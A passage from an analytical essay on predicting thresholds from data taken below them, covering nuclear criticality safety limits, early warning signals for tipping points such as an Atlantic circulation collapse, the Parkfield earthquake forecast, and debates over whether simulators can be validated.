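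An analyst first selects experiments that resemble the planned operation in their nuclear fuel, other materials and neutron energies. The NRC's 2001 guide calls for a technical justification if the analyst uses fewer than ten, and the NRC's current guidance describes sets of tens or hundreds as common. Experiments from one laboratory or with one batch of material may share an error, so the analyst should draw on several independent series.

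The analyst then simulates every experiment with the same code, nuclear data and important settings that will be used for the real operation. Even a software update requires a check that the old validation still applies. Dividing each calculated k by the experimental value gives a ratio that would be exactly 1 if the code and the experiment were perfect. The bias is the average ratio minus 1:

$$\beta = \bar{k} - 1$$

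A negative bias means the code tends to underestimate k, which is the dangerous direction. If the bias is positive, the 2001 guide sets it to zero, so an operator can't use a code's past overestimates to justify going closer to the threshold.

The next step is to allow for scatter. Let s be the standard deviation of the ratios, and let σ be the typical uncertainty of one ratio, from the experiment and the calculation together. The analyst combines them as

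$$S_p = \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

and multiplies the result by a factor K from a table of one-sided tolerance limits. With K = 2.911 for 10 experiments, or 2.065 for 50, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar systems would give a ratio above the resulting limit, provided that the ratios follow a bell curve.

The allowance has to cover the spread of individual results, because the planned operation counts as another member of the same population as the experiments. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller and shrinks towards zero as experiments accumulate, so using it by mistake would make the allowance far too small. The NRC documented this problem in a 2011 notice.

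### Setting the limit

The upper subcritical limit, which the 2001 guide calls the upper safety limit, is the highest calculated k that the operator may treat as safely below 1:

$$\text{USL} = 1 + \beta - K S_p - \Delta_{\text{sm}} - \Delta_{\text{aoa}}$$

Here Δ_sm is an extra subcritical margin, which the 2001 guide requires to be at least 0.02. The last term, Δ_aoa, is a further margin for operations outside the range of the experiments, and is otherwise zero. An operation passes if its calculated k, plus twice the statistical uncertainty of that calculation, is below the limit. It must pass under normal conditions and under any credible abnormal ones.

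Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratio is 0.996, the scatter s is 0.004 and the typical uncertainty σ is 0.003, so S_p is 0.005. The operation lies slightly outside the range of the experiments, so the analyst adds 0.01.

| Step (invented numbers) | 20 experiments | 10 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Bias | −0.0040 | −0.0040 |
| Allowance for scatter, K × 0.005 | −0.0120 | −0.0146 |
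| Subcritical margin | −0.0200 | −0.0200 |
| Margin for going outside the range | −0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| Upper subcritical limit | 0.9540 | 0.9514 |

If the code calculates a k of 0.950 with an uncertainty of 0.001, engineers add twice the uncertainty and compare 0.952 with the limit. The operation passes with 20 validation experiments but fails with 10, even though the code performed equally well in both cases. Unlike in a t-test, having fewer experiments makes it harder to pass.

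The last two margins, which rest largely on engineering judgement, account for about two thirds of the difference between 1 and the limit of 0.954. The proportion is about the same in the 2001 guide's example, which has 25 experiments. There the bias is −0.0002, the allowance for scatter is 0.024, and the other two margins add up to 0.05, so the limit is 0.926.

Analysts justify the subcritical margin by asking how much k changes when a physical condition changes. For example, if a container's dimensions can vary by half an inch and that changes k by 0.01, a margin of 0.02 is acceptable under the guide. The margin may have to be larger if safety depends on people following procedures rather than on physical barriers. NRC staff guidance in the Federal Register (2006) distinguishes the margin in k from the margin in physical conditions. The distinction matters because 0.02 in k may correspond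 to a large physical change in one system and a small one in another.

The allowance for scatter also depends on the results following a bell curve. In the guide's example, 25 results pass a standard test for normality with a score of 0.9182, just above the cutoff of 0.918. The guide also permits using a weighted average in this test, which lowers the score to 0.9177, so the same results fail. If the data fail, the analyst starts from the lowest of the 25 ratios, subtracts its uncertainty, and subtracts a further 0.02 because 25 results are too few for this method. This lowers the limit from 0.926 to 0.910. In its current guidance, the NRC acknowledges that the earlier publications gave no basis for these small-sample margins, but considers them conservative because they are large compared with the errors of modern codes.

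Passing such a test is weak evidence. The current guidance includes an experiment with simulated data from a skewed population, with 10% of values in a region where a bell curve has 5%. With 50 results, the same test detected the difference only 13% of the time.

### When no benchmark matches

The average error can hide a trend. In the 2001 example, the code overestimates k by about 0.9% on average in the experiments with the least hydrogen relative to fuel and underestimates it by about 1.3% in those with the most, so the errors nearly cancel in the overall average. With only the minimum margin of 0.02, a single limit for the whole set would be 0.956, but a limit that accounts for the trend falls to 0.932 at the high-hydrogen end.

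If an operation lies outside the range of the existing experiments, the analyst first looks for more experiments. If there are none, the analyst varies only the condition in question, studies how the calculated k and the bias respond, and adds a margin. The 2001 guide treats an extension of 5% to 10% as large, and says that beyond 10% the analyst should generally add experiments. Statistical bands around a fitted trend widen outside the data, but they assume that the trend continues and can't account for an error in nuclear data that none of the experiments tested.

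Predicting a case that lies between two groups of experiments can be just as risky. The NRC's current guidance combines experiments on uranium solutions, where slow neutrons cause most of the fissions, with experiments on uranium metal, where fast neutrons do. It uses the combined trend to predict the bias for a solution made with heavy water, whose neutron energies lie between the two groups. The trend predicts a bias of −0.002, but the true bias is −0.0125. This error of about 0.010 would use up half of the minimum subcritical margin. The two groups test almost entirely different parts of the nuclear data, even though the case looks like interpolation on a plot of neutron energy.

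Analysts therefore also use a similarity index, c_k, to compare an operation with an experiment. It estimates how strongly errors in the nuclear data would affect k in both systems in the same way, and a value of 1 means the two would share those errors completely. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which developed the technique, has considered experiments above 0.9 similar and those from 0.8 to 0.9 marginal. *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* (Marshall, Greene and colleagues, 2025) provides companion guidance on such methods.

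Whisper, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, requires more experimental evidence when the available experiments match the simulated system less closely. By default, the experiments' similarity weights must add up to 25, but if the best match has a similarity index of 0.95, the target rises to 30. Whisper also adds 0.005 to the safety margin to allow for undetected errors in the code.

The index depends on estimates of how uncertain the nuclear data are, so it changes when those estimates are revised. For one type of used reactor fuel, early assessments found a few suitable experiments among those with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. After an update to the uncertainty estimates, only one French series of these experiments, made to imitate used fuel, reached 0.8. A later version of the estimates made some of the others look suitable again.

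NRC staff have recommended against using data from operating reactors to validate calculations for used fuel. A running reactor has a k of 1, but nobody measures the detailed temperatures and water densities inside it, so analysts have to simplify them. The correct k for the simplified model may then differ from 1 by an unknown amount.

According to notes from an NRC meeting, a new experiment costs $425,000 to $2.1 million and takes two to four and a half years. The same notes report that a search for existing experiments relevant to one transport package found more than 175 with an index above 0.9. Other applications have only a few relevant experiments. Perfetti and Rearden (2019) tested methods of estimating the bias in such cases. They note that operators then have to show the regulator that they understand the simulation's limitations, and often have to add margin.

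### What a new field would have to build

A contest gives an estimate of how wrong modellers are on one unfamiliar problem, which isn't enough to decide how strong to make a part. An engineer could use the errors to set a safety margin, but only by assuming that the next problem is about as hard as the ones in the contest, and three shapes are a small sample to support that assumption.

The criticality limit lets an operator make a safe decision without knowing exactly how much more material would start a chain reaction, as long as the calculated k stays below the limit. This reduces capacity, because the limit rules out some arrangements that would have been safe. The NRC warns in its current guidance that more margin doesn't compensate for a poorly characterised system or an inaccurate calculation.

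The practice works partly because, unusually, most critical experiments sit almost exactly at the threshold, so analysts know how the codes behave there. They also have a continuous quantity with a known critical value and a physical theory that helps them judge which old experiments are relevant. Someone who has seen a system only far below its threshold has none of this and can't calculate a comparable margin. Subtracting 0.02 on a different scale would be arbitrary, and safety margins below AI capability thresholds have the same problem.

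Keeping a margin also works only if it is acceptable to stay on the safe side of the threshold. That is true when storing nuclear fuel, but a fusion designer has to cross the threshold, and the laser limits how far past it they can aim.

A new field could probably organise a contest sooner. It would need affordable, repeatable tests, several teams willing to publish predictions that may be wrong, and an organiser who can keep the results secret. The teams would also have to agree beforehand on what to predict and how to measure it. This was fairly easy for Sandia, because a laboratory can record force, displacement and the path of a crack. Agreeing is harder where experts still dispute what counts as crossing the threshold.

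## Can data from below a tipping point show when it will come?

Criticality analysts can test their codes on thousands of experiments at the threshold. Climate scientists and ecologists often have only one system, which has not yet crossed its threshold, and a record of its ordinary fluctuations. Some of them look for a warning in how those fluctuations change. Near a fold, the point where a resting state disappears, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

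### Critical slowing down

In the fold equation, dx/dt = μ + x², a small push away from the resting state fades at a rate of 2√(−μ). This rate is 2 at μ = −1, 1 at μ = −0.25, and zero at the fold. Nobody can push an ocean current to see how fast it recovers, so researchers let the weather do the pushing and measure the state at regular intervals. For small disturbances, the measurements approximately follow

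$$x(t+1) = \alpha\,x(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the deviation from the resting state, α is the fraction of it that survives one interval, and the noise has variance s². While conditions are steady, the variance V is the same at every step. The new noise is independent of x(t), so the variances add:

$$V = \alpha^2 V + s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{s^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is α. As recovery slows, α approaches 1, so both the autocorrelation and the variance rise.

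| α | Variance | Time for half of a push to fade | Independent values per 100 measurements | Position μ, if α = 0.5 at μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33s² | 1 interval | 60 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26s² | 6.6 intervals | 10.5 | −0.023 |
| 0.99 | 50.3s² | 69 intervals | 1 | −0.0002 |

The signal comes late (last column). Halfway to the fold, α has risen only from 0.5 to 0.61, and it reaches 0.9 when the system has covered about 98% of the distance. The variance is also harder to estimate near the fold (fourth column), because successive measurements are so similar that 100 of them contain only as much information about it as ten independent measurements, or even one.

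### Jumps without a warning

If a random disturbance tips a system while μ stays constant, recovery is no slower just before the jump than it was years earlier, so recovery times cannot be used to predict the jump.

If μ changes quickly, the warning can come too late. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated the fold equation 10,000 times with a steadily changing μ. The autocorrelation approached 1 and the variance rose sharply just before the jump, but μ had passed the threshold long before. Lohmann calculated these statistics across thousands of runs. A researcher with one record has to subtract the trend and calculate them in a sliding time window, which made the signal much weaker in Lohmann's simulations. It is also uncertain whether the usual indicators work when fast change tips a system that never reaches a fold.

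Some thresholds are switches. Boiler pressure fluctuates the same way just below the safety valve's setting as it does far below it, because the valve has no effect until it opens.

The signal can also appear when no collapse is coming. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) conclude in *Early warning signals* that some systems show critical slowing down without shifting abruptly, and that some shift abruptly without showing it. Even a genuine signal doesn't show which state the system will shift to. Lohmann notes that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or southern part has collapsed.

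### How often do the warnings fail?

The best-known field test was a rare experiment on a whole ecosystem. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues describe gradually adding top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the transition was complete. The comparison helps to rule out weather as the cause.

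In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter calls the result a validated warning system but adds that it needs intense, continuous monitoring. "Validated" seems too strong for a result from one altered lake. By the formula for successes in a row, we can conclude from one success, with 95% confidence, only that the method works at least 5% of the time. The team also knew a shift was likely because they were causing it, and the signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising.

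A fair test must count both missed transitions and false alarms. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings use the receiver operating characteristic, a tool from signal detection. It plots the share of real transitions detected against the share of stable systems that trigger a false alarm, for every possible alarm level. This lets them compare how sensitive different indicators and data sets are.

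Suppose that α is 0.5 in stable systems and 0.7 in those approaching a fold, which by then have covered nearly three quarters of the distance. The standard error of an estimate of α from n measurements is about √((1 − α²)/n), which gives these approximate rates:

| Measurements | Alarm if estimated α exceeds | Real approaches detected | False alarms among stable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 50% | 5% |
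| 50 | 0.6 | 84% | 21% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 98% | 5% |

With 50 measurements, lowering the alarm level catches more real approaches to a tipping point but quadruples the false alarms. Improving both rates requires more data, which for an annual record would mean waiting another 150 years.

How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on how common transitions are. If one monitored system in ten is approaching a fold, an alarm of the kind in the second row is right only 31% of the time. In ecology, the proportion of systems approaching a fold may be even lower. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which abrupt responses to small changes in conditions were rarely detectable.

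Boettiger and Hastings have also warned that studying only systems that collapsed introduces bias. Such a sample contains no stable systems, so it cannot be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. It can also create a spurious signal. If a thousand balls roll about in identical valleys that never change, a few may escape by chance. Each of these balls has to climb the slope just before escaping, so its last few positions are all unusually high, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation at the end of its record. A researcher who collects only the records of escaped balls will find a "warning" in many of them, even though no valley grew shallower. The underlying mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given a signal.

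Neural networks might detect patterns that these two statistics miss. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) describes EWSNet, a network trained only on simulations of simple theoretical models. The paper reports that EWSNet reliably predicts observed transitions, from rapid climate changes to collapses of animal populations. This is encouraging given how the network was trained, but the observed transitions had already happened, so these predictions are hindcasts, and their success mainly measures the detection rate.

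The training set also contains an assumption about how common transitions are. If half of the simulated records end in a transition, a network's estimate of a 90% chance for a new record rests on the assumption that half of all real systems are about to tip. If the true proportion is 5%, the same evidence implies a chance of about 32%. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023), in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, hope to exploit the similarity of the signals across many systems. Lohmann is more cautious about using machine learning for the climate, because there are few observations to train on and the climate could physically behave in many ways.

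### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold deep water south. It may have a fold because the current carries salt north, which makes the water there denser and helps it sink. A weaker current carries less salt, which weakens it further. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) looked for warning signs of a collapse and also estimated its date.

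Researchers have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. To remove global warming from this record, they subtracted twice the global average change. They then assumed that the circulation follows the fold equation with random noise of constant strength and that μ has moved towards the threshold at a constant rate since 1924.

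Under these assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated it in a sliding 55-year window and extended the line to zero, which gave 2057. Their second method, which fits the equation directly to the whole record, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

The interval has changed twice. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in their preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the original article. In August 2025, they published a correction that kept the same model but fixed an error in their code, which gave the current interval.

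Their figures also imply that the warning is useful only for a limited time. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable around 1998. By about 2037, a random jump would be expected within 50 years, so the circulation could well collapse before μ reaches the threshold.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the second method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip, but whose average drifted downwards and whose noise became more strongly correlated over time. The method gave a finite collapse date for every record. Its equation always contains a threshold, so getting a date is not evidence that the system has a threshold.

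Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to other data. The temperature data set that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills gaps in a way that makes early fluctuations too small, so at least part of its rise in variance is artificial. With the same stand-in for the circulation but other data sets, the estimated collapse dates ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other stand-ins, they extended beyond 4700, and some simulated versions of the data gave no collapse at all, so Ben-Yami and colleagues summarise the range as 2050 to infinity.

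They also point out that disturbances in the fitted model fade in about four months, while the circulation in climate models varies mostly over 5 to 100 years. This suggests the fit may describe the sea surface better than the deep circulation.

In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) repeated the critique against the corrected dates. They added a cubic term to the equation, which lets it describe either a fold or a smooth, reversible decline. The new equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed no collapse. It also scored better on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. On one of these, the Bayesian information criterion, the difference was 5, which corresponds very roughly to odds of 12 to 1 in its favour. They then simulated 1,000 records from this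 fit, none of which contained a collapse. Applied to these records, the original method still typically predicted a collapse in the middle of this century.

The example with two fitted feedback curves had the same problem, but both curves contained a threshold. Here, the data do not even show whether a threshold exists within the forecast range.

Even if the original equation is right, the 95% confidence interval is too narrow. It should contain the true date in at least 95% of simulations, but when Morr and colleagues chose conditions with a true date of 3924, the original code's interval almost never did. In a less extreme case, with a true date of 2174, the interval ended by 2109 in about 15% of simulations. Much of the problem comes from a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages certain parameter values.

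| Analysis of the same record with the original equation | 95% range for the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2037 to 2109 |
| Penalty removed, original code | 2042 to 2834 |
| Penalty removed, improved code | 2042 to 5108 |
| Bayesian fit with a weaker prior | 2055 to 2512 |

These results are strong evidence that the dates are unreliable, but they don't show that the circulation is safe. Morr and colleagues don't dispute that it could collapse or that it may already have become less stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen said their forecast depends on the model being approximately correct, and acknowledged that a collapse might be only partial. They also found that subtracting the global average once instead of twice delays the estimated collapse to 2123.

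It is less clear whether the circulation is losing stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues think the choice of data affects this question much less than it affects the predicted date, and cite earlier work in which slower recovery remained significant across data sets. However, Morr and colleagues report that the record used for the 2023 forecast no longer passes the original significance test after they correct the averaging and exclude areas covered by sea ice. Lohmann adds that fluctuations have grown in some areas of the ocean and shrunk in others nearby. In several climate models, the strength of the circulation shows no warning sign before it collapses.

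Climate models may instead make the circulation too stable. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of models, but was less confident in this finding than in earlier assessments. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds declining stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, in both models and observations. The models match the observed signal only at levels of warming above the Paris Agreement's goal, so the real circulation might tip much earlier than they suggest. If the models are too stable, the absence of a collapse in them is only weak evidence that the real circulation won't collapse this century.

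Another approach is to look for a warning tied to a known mechanism. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a complex climate model and found that the usual statistics depended on which years they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from observation-based estimates that the real circulation is on course to tip. In another simulation, described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Such a shift would be easier to recognise than a gradual rise in variance. But both signals come from simulated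 collapses, and the real ocean may behave differently.

The available record is also short. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline would take at least 29 to 67 years of direct measurements. Counting from 2004, that would be 2033 to 2071 at the earliest, so a collapse near the start of the disputed interval could come before the measurements show a decline.

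### The Parkfield forecast

Moderate earthquakes struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) expected the next before 1993. The US Geological Survey gives their window as 1985 to 1993, with 95% confidence, and says a national panel of experts had endorsed the underlying method. Researchers installed instruments to record the build-up to the earthquake, but it came in 2004, 11 years after the window closed.

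The past earthquakes gave little support for such a narrow window. The five gaps between them average 22 years, with a standard deviation of about 7. If gaps follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from roughly 0 to 44 years, which extends to 2010. The actual gap of 38 years lies inside it. The average gap is known to within about 3 years, but a prediction for a single gap, like a criticality limit, must account for the scatter of individual values.

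If earthquakes struck at random, about once every 22 years, the chance of none in the nine-year window would be 66%, compared with 5% under the published forecast. None came, which favours the random model by about 13 to 1. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, similarly find that a simple null hypothesis could account for the 2004 earthquake. They add that the earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, and that the prediction was too vague in several respects. The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) says only that the timing "clearly failed".

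The forecast was still useful as a test because it gave a place, an approximate size, a deadline and a probability in advance. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues recommended concentrating on better predictions of the strength and location of damaging shaking.

### Scoring a warning

A warning can be called a false alarm only if it has a deadline. The Atlantic forecast's apparent deadline, 2109, refers to when μ reaches the threshold. Nobody can observe that moment, and the collapse itself could come earlier or later. The forecast also assumes that emissions continue on their current path, so it would not be proved wrong if governments cut emissions and the circulation survived.

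Researchers can score the method much sooner by using simulated collapses. Ben-Yami and colleagues cite a study that applied it to a collapse in a complex climate model and found that most 150-year stretches of data did not give an accurate date. A more complete test would be a blind contest like Sandia's, with many simulated records, including some without a transition. This would measure both false alarms and misses, but only for systems that resemble the simulations.

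Testers should count lead time from the day someone could have issued the warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen plot each value at the middle of its 50-year window, so the signal that emerges around 1970 on their graph uses data up to about 1995. Lead time also depends on where the count ends. In the lake experiment, the lead of more than a year ran until the transition was complete, so a manager trying to prevent the shift would have had less time.

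The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of responding. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends reporting the probability of a transition, not just whether a signal is present. In the simplest case, acting makes sense if that probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. An alarm that is right 31% of the time would justify a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, but not one that costs half of it.

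## Can validation establish that a simulator is accurate?

Fusion designers, criticality analysts and climate scientists all compare their models with measurements, then often rely on them in conditions where nobody has measured anything. In the early 1990s, hydrologists who modelled groundwater flow began to argue about whether such comparisons justify calling a model "validated". Governments were using groundwater models to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place.

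### The sceptics' case

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, treat a model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove, and call validation "a futile objective". They use cases from South Dakota, New Mexico and California to show that more than one set of parameters can fit the same data. They say testing still improves models. They also worry about how the public understands the word "validated", which Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, write gives a model an "aura of correctness" that many modellers would not claim for it.

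*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) distinguishes closed systems, such as a mathematical proof, from open ones, which depend on things missing from the description. In its example, a writer promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a friend finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it left out that possibility. Likewise, when a simulator's prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of the extra assumptions needed to run it, such as the permeability of rock that nobody has drilled.

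A successful prediction is also hard to interpret. If the friend finds the writer at home, it isn't necessarily raining, because the writer may be working despite good weather. Concluding that it is raining would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Different models may make the same prediction, a problem called equifinality, and two errors in one model may cancel. At NIF in 2012, for example, a correction to the X-rays partly made up for a faulty description of the capsule wall.

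A good match with past data may not last either. A small input error that is harmless over the years on record can grow over longer periods, or the system itself can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked a model's old predictions, and none of the five models had predicted accurately. Five cases is a small sample, though, and a method that works 45% of the time would still fail in all five about 5% of the time.

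The logical argument is sound, but it applies to every empirical claim, including many that people rely on without hesitation, so it can't show which models deserve trust. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can confirm a model to some degree, and that a flaw becomes less likely as the model's successes grow in number and variety. The point about cancelling errors seems more important in practice, because modellers often can't find out whether errors have cancelled.

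### What engineers claim instead

*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) treats validation as a measurement of accuracy, which doesn't require proof that the model is true. The National Research Council agrees with the sceptics that nobody can justify a bare statement that a model is "validated", and recommends that every such statement specify the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions. For example, the FDA's nozzle test would support the statement that, at the lower flow rate, the simulator predicts the peak stress to within about a third, which is accurate enough to show that the stress stays below 100 pascals.

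*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that engineers routinely use models they know to be false, such as Newtonian mechanics. Such a model can still make valid predictions if its faults don't significantly affect the quantity being predicted. The National Research Council warns that demanding proof can keep people from acting when they should. It doesn't expect anyone to prove soon that a climate model is accurate in detail, but ignoring the predictions of climate models could have serious consequences.

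*On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews the original dispute, in which some hydrologists gave a similar answer. Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues argued in 1992 that nobody seriously doubts the foundations of a groundwater model, which are the conservation of mass and Darcy's law. Darcy's law relates the flow of water through the ground to differences in pressure. The parameters and the layout of the rock are uncertain, and testing the model on data not used to fit it increases confidence in both.

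Another hydrologist, Vít Klemeš, proposed making these tests progressively harder. In the hardest version, modellers might fit the model to one river basin in wet years and test it on a neighbouring basin in dry years. The equivalent test for a threshold would be to fit the simulator only to the experiments furthest below the threshold and check whether it predicts the ones closest to the threshold.

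### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker generalizes a similar idea in *Model Evaluation*. She argues that people should assess a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose, which differs from how accurately it represents its target. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. A simulation that takes a month to run is inadequate for forecasting a NIF shot two weeks away, however accurate it is. In a later handbook chapter with the same main title, Parker (2024) lists obstacles to any evaluation, including scarce observations and models too opaque to understand.

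A model of herbicide resistance shows how much can depend on the purpose. Thornby, Diggle and Walker (2009), in *Real-world recommendations*, simulated a weed that evolves resistance to glyphosate and compared the result with a resistant population in an Australian field. In the model, the share of resistant plants rises fairly abruptly, from 49% after 15 years to over 97% after 18. In the field, about 40% to 60% of the plants were resistant when scientists confirmed resistance, some 21 years after the first spraying. The model reached that level after 14 to 17 years.

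Thornby and colleagues could not say whether the model had passed or failed, because nobody had recorded the year of the first spraying, the number of sprayings, or how common the resistance gene was at the start. An error of four to seven years would matter a lot to a farmer deciding when to stop relying on glyphosate, but much less to one deciding whether to combine it with other herbicides from the beginning.

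The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide what counts as adequate. Oreskes and colleagues criticised an earlier proposal that let modellers relax the standard if their data were too uncertain to meet it. Fixing the purpose and the tolerance before the test would prevent this, but some tests would then have no clear result, as with the herbicide model.

### Using the same data twice

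Many scientists believe that data used to fit a model can't also count as evidence for it, so they often divide the data, fit the model to one part, and test it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does badly on the test and modellers then adjust it again, so the test data become part of the fit too.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl challenged the rule itself in their 2013 paper *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. They argue that using the same data for both purposes is entirely proper in a Bayesian analysis. The evidence for a model M with unknown inputs θ is

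$$P(\text{data}\mid M) = \int P(\text{data}\mid\theta, M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

This averages the fit over all the values of θ the prior allows, so one value that happens to fit does little to raise a flexible model's score. The same data also show which values of θ are more probable.

For example, compare the feedback equation y = ax/(1 − gx), which has a threshold, with the straight line y = ax, which has none. Suppose again that measurements with 10% errors at x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fall exactly on the feedback curve with a = 1 and g = 0.8. If the prior for g is flat from 0 to 2, the data favour the feedback equation by only 1.4 to 1. If it is flat from 0 to 3, they slightly favour the straight line. With the first prior, adding a fourth measurement at x = 0.5 raises the ratio to about 37 to 1. All four measurements both help to fit a and g and count as evidence of feedback.

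However, these odds only compare two equations, and both may be wrong. Steele and Werndl caution that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted, although they don't blame the double use of data. A close fit is not by itself evidence of accuracy, because an equation with two adjustable parameters can match almost any two measurements exactly.

I think the rule against using the same data twice is still sensible in practice, because modellers also change their equations after seeing the data, and no prior distribution accounts for those changes. Blind contests and forecasts fixed in advance avoid the problem.

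### When the use lies beyond the tests

The engineers' reply works well if the intended use falls inside the validation domain, but threshold models are usually used outside it. The National Research Council acknowledges that a model may lack a process that hardly matters in the tests but matters in the prediction. It suggests describing the domain by physical regime as well as by numbers. A model that ignores melting, for example, would then be outside its domain as soon as the material melts, even if the temperature had risen by only 1%.

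Extrapolation can succeed when no such change occurs. The National Research Council describes a simulator of the load on a car's suspension as it hits a pothole. Engineers estimated the simulator's error from seven test drives in one vehicle and assumed the same proportional error for a new one. Their corrected predictions for the new vehicle were considerably more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

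Oliver and colleagues set out conditions for predicting a quantity that nobody has observed. They write the model in two parts:

$$R(u,\tau;r)=0, \qquad \tau \approx \tau_m(u;s,\theta)$$

R is a theory that nobody doubts in the conditions of the prediction, such as the conservation of energy. It determines the system's state u under conditions r, but only given a quantity τ that the theory doesn't supply. A less reliable formula, τ_m, estimates τ. This "embedded model" has its own conditions s and fitted parameters θ, and modellers may use it only within the range of s where it has been fitted and tested. They should also put the discrepancy term inside this formula, where the error arises, instead of adding it to the final output. They also need to check that the tests were demanding enough, partly by working out how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the model.

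A falling ball shows why the two sets of conditions matter. Here R is Newton's second law, τ is air resistance, and the embedded formula makes resistance proportional to the square of the speed. Suppose a basketball has a terminal speed of 20 metres per second, and experimenters time drops from 20, 40 and 60 metres. By the end of the longest drop, the ball is falling at 19.5 metres per second. A drop of 1,000 metres is about 17 times as high as the highest test, but the ball's speed never exceeds the tested range by more than 3%, so there is good reason to trust the model's prediction that the fall will take 51 seconds.

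The alternative is to ignore air resistance and add a correction proportional to the height to the drop time. The best correction of this kind matches all three drops to within about 0.1 seconds, the size of the measurement error in the National Research Council's version of the experiment. It predicts a drop time of only 28 seconds for 1,000 metres.

Even the better model can fail if there is a threshold. Above a critical speed, which depends on a ball's size and surface, the airflow around it changes and the resistance drops steeply. If this happened just above 19.5 metres per second and halved the resistance, the original formula would still have matched all three tests, but the ball would accelerate to 28 metres per second and fall 1,000 metres in about 38 seconds.

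Crossing a threshold thus tends to take embedded formulas outside their tested range. Energy is conserved on both sides of ignition, but the formulas for heating and heat loss have to work at temperatures that earlier shots never reached. Tests below a threshold may also be too easy to pass. In the feedback equation with g = 0.8, raising g by 1% changes the output by 0.3% at x = 0.3, but by about a third at x = 1.2, just below the threshold. A measurement at x = 0.3 with a 10% error can't detect the 0.3% change.

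Oliver and colleagues also describe a check by Ivo Babuška and others that requires no measurements beyond the threshold. Analysts fit the model separately to each set of experiments and compare the predictions. If the predictions differ enough to affect the decision, the model isn't ready for that use. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is ready, since all the fits may omit the same physics.

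### Allowing for unknown physics

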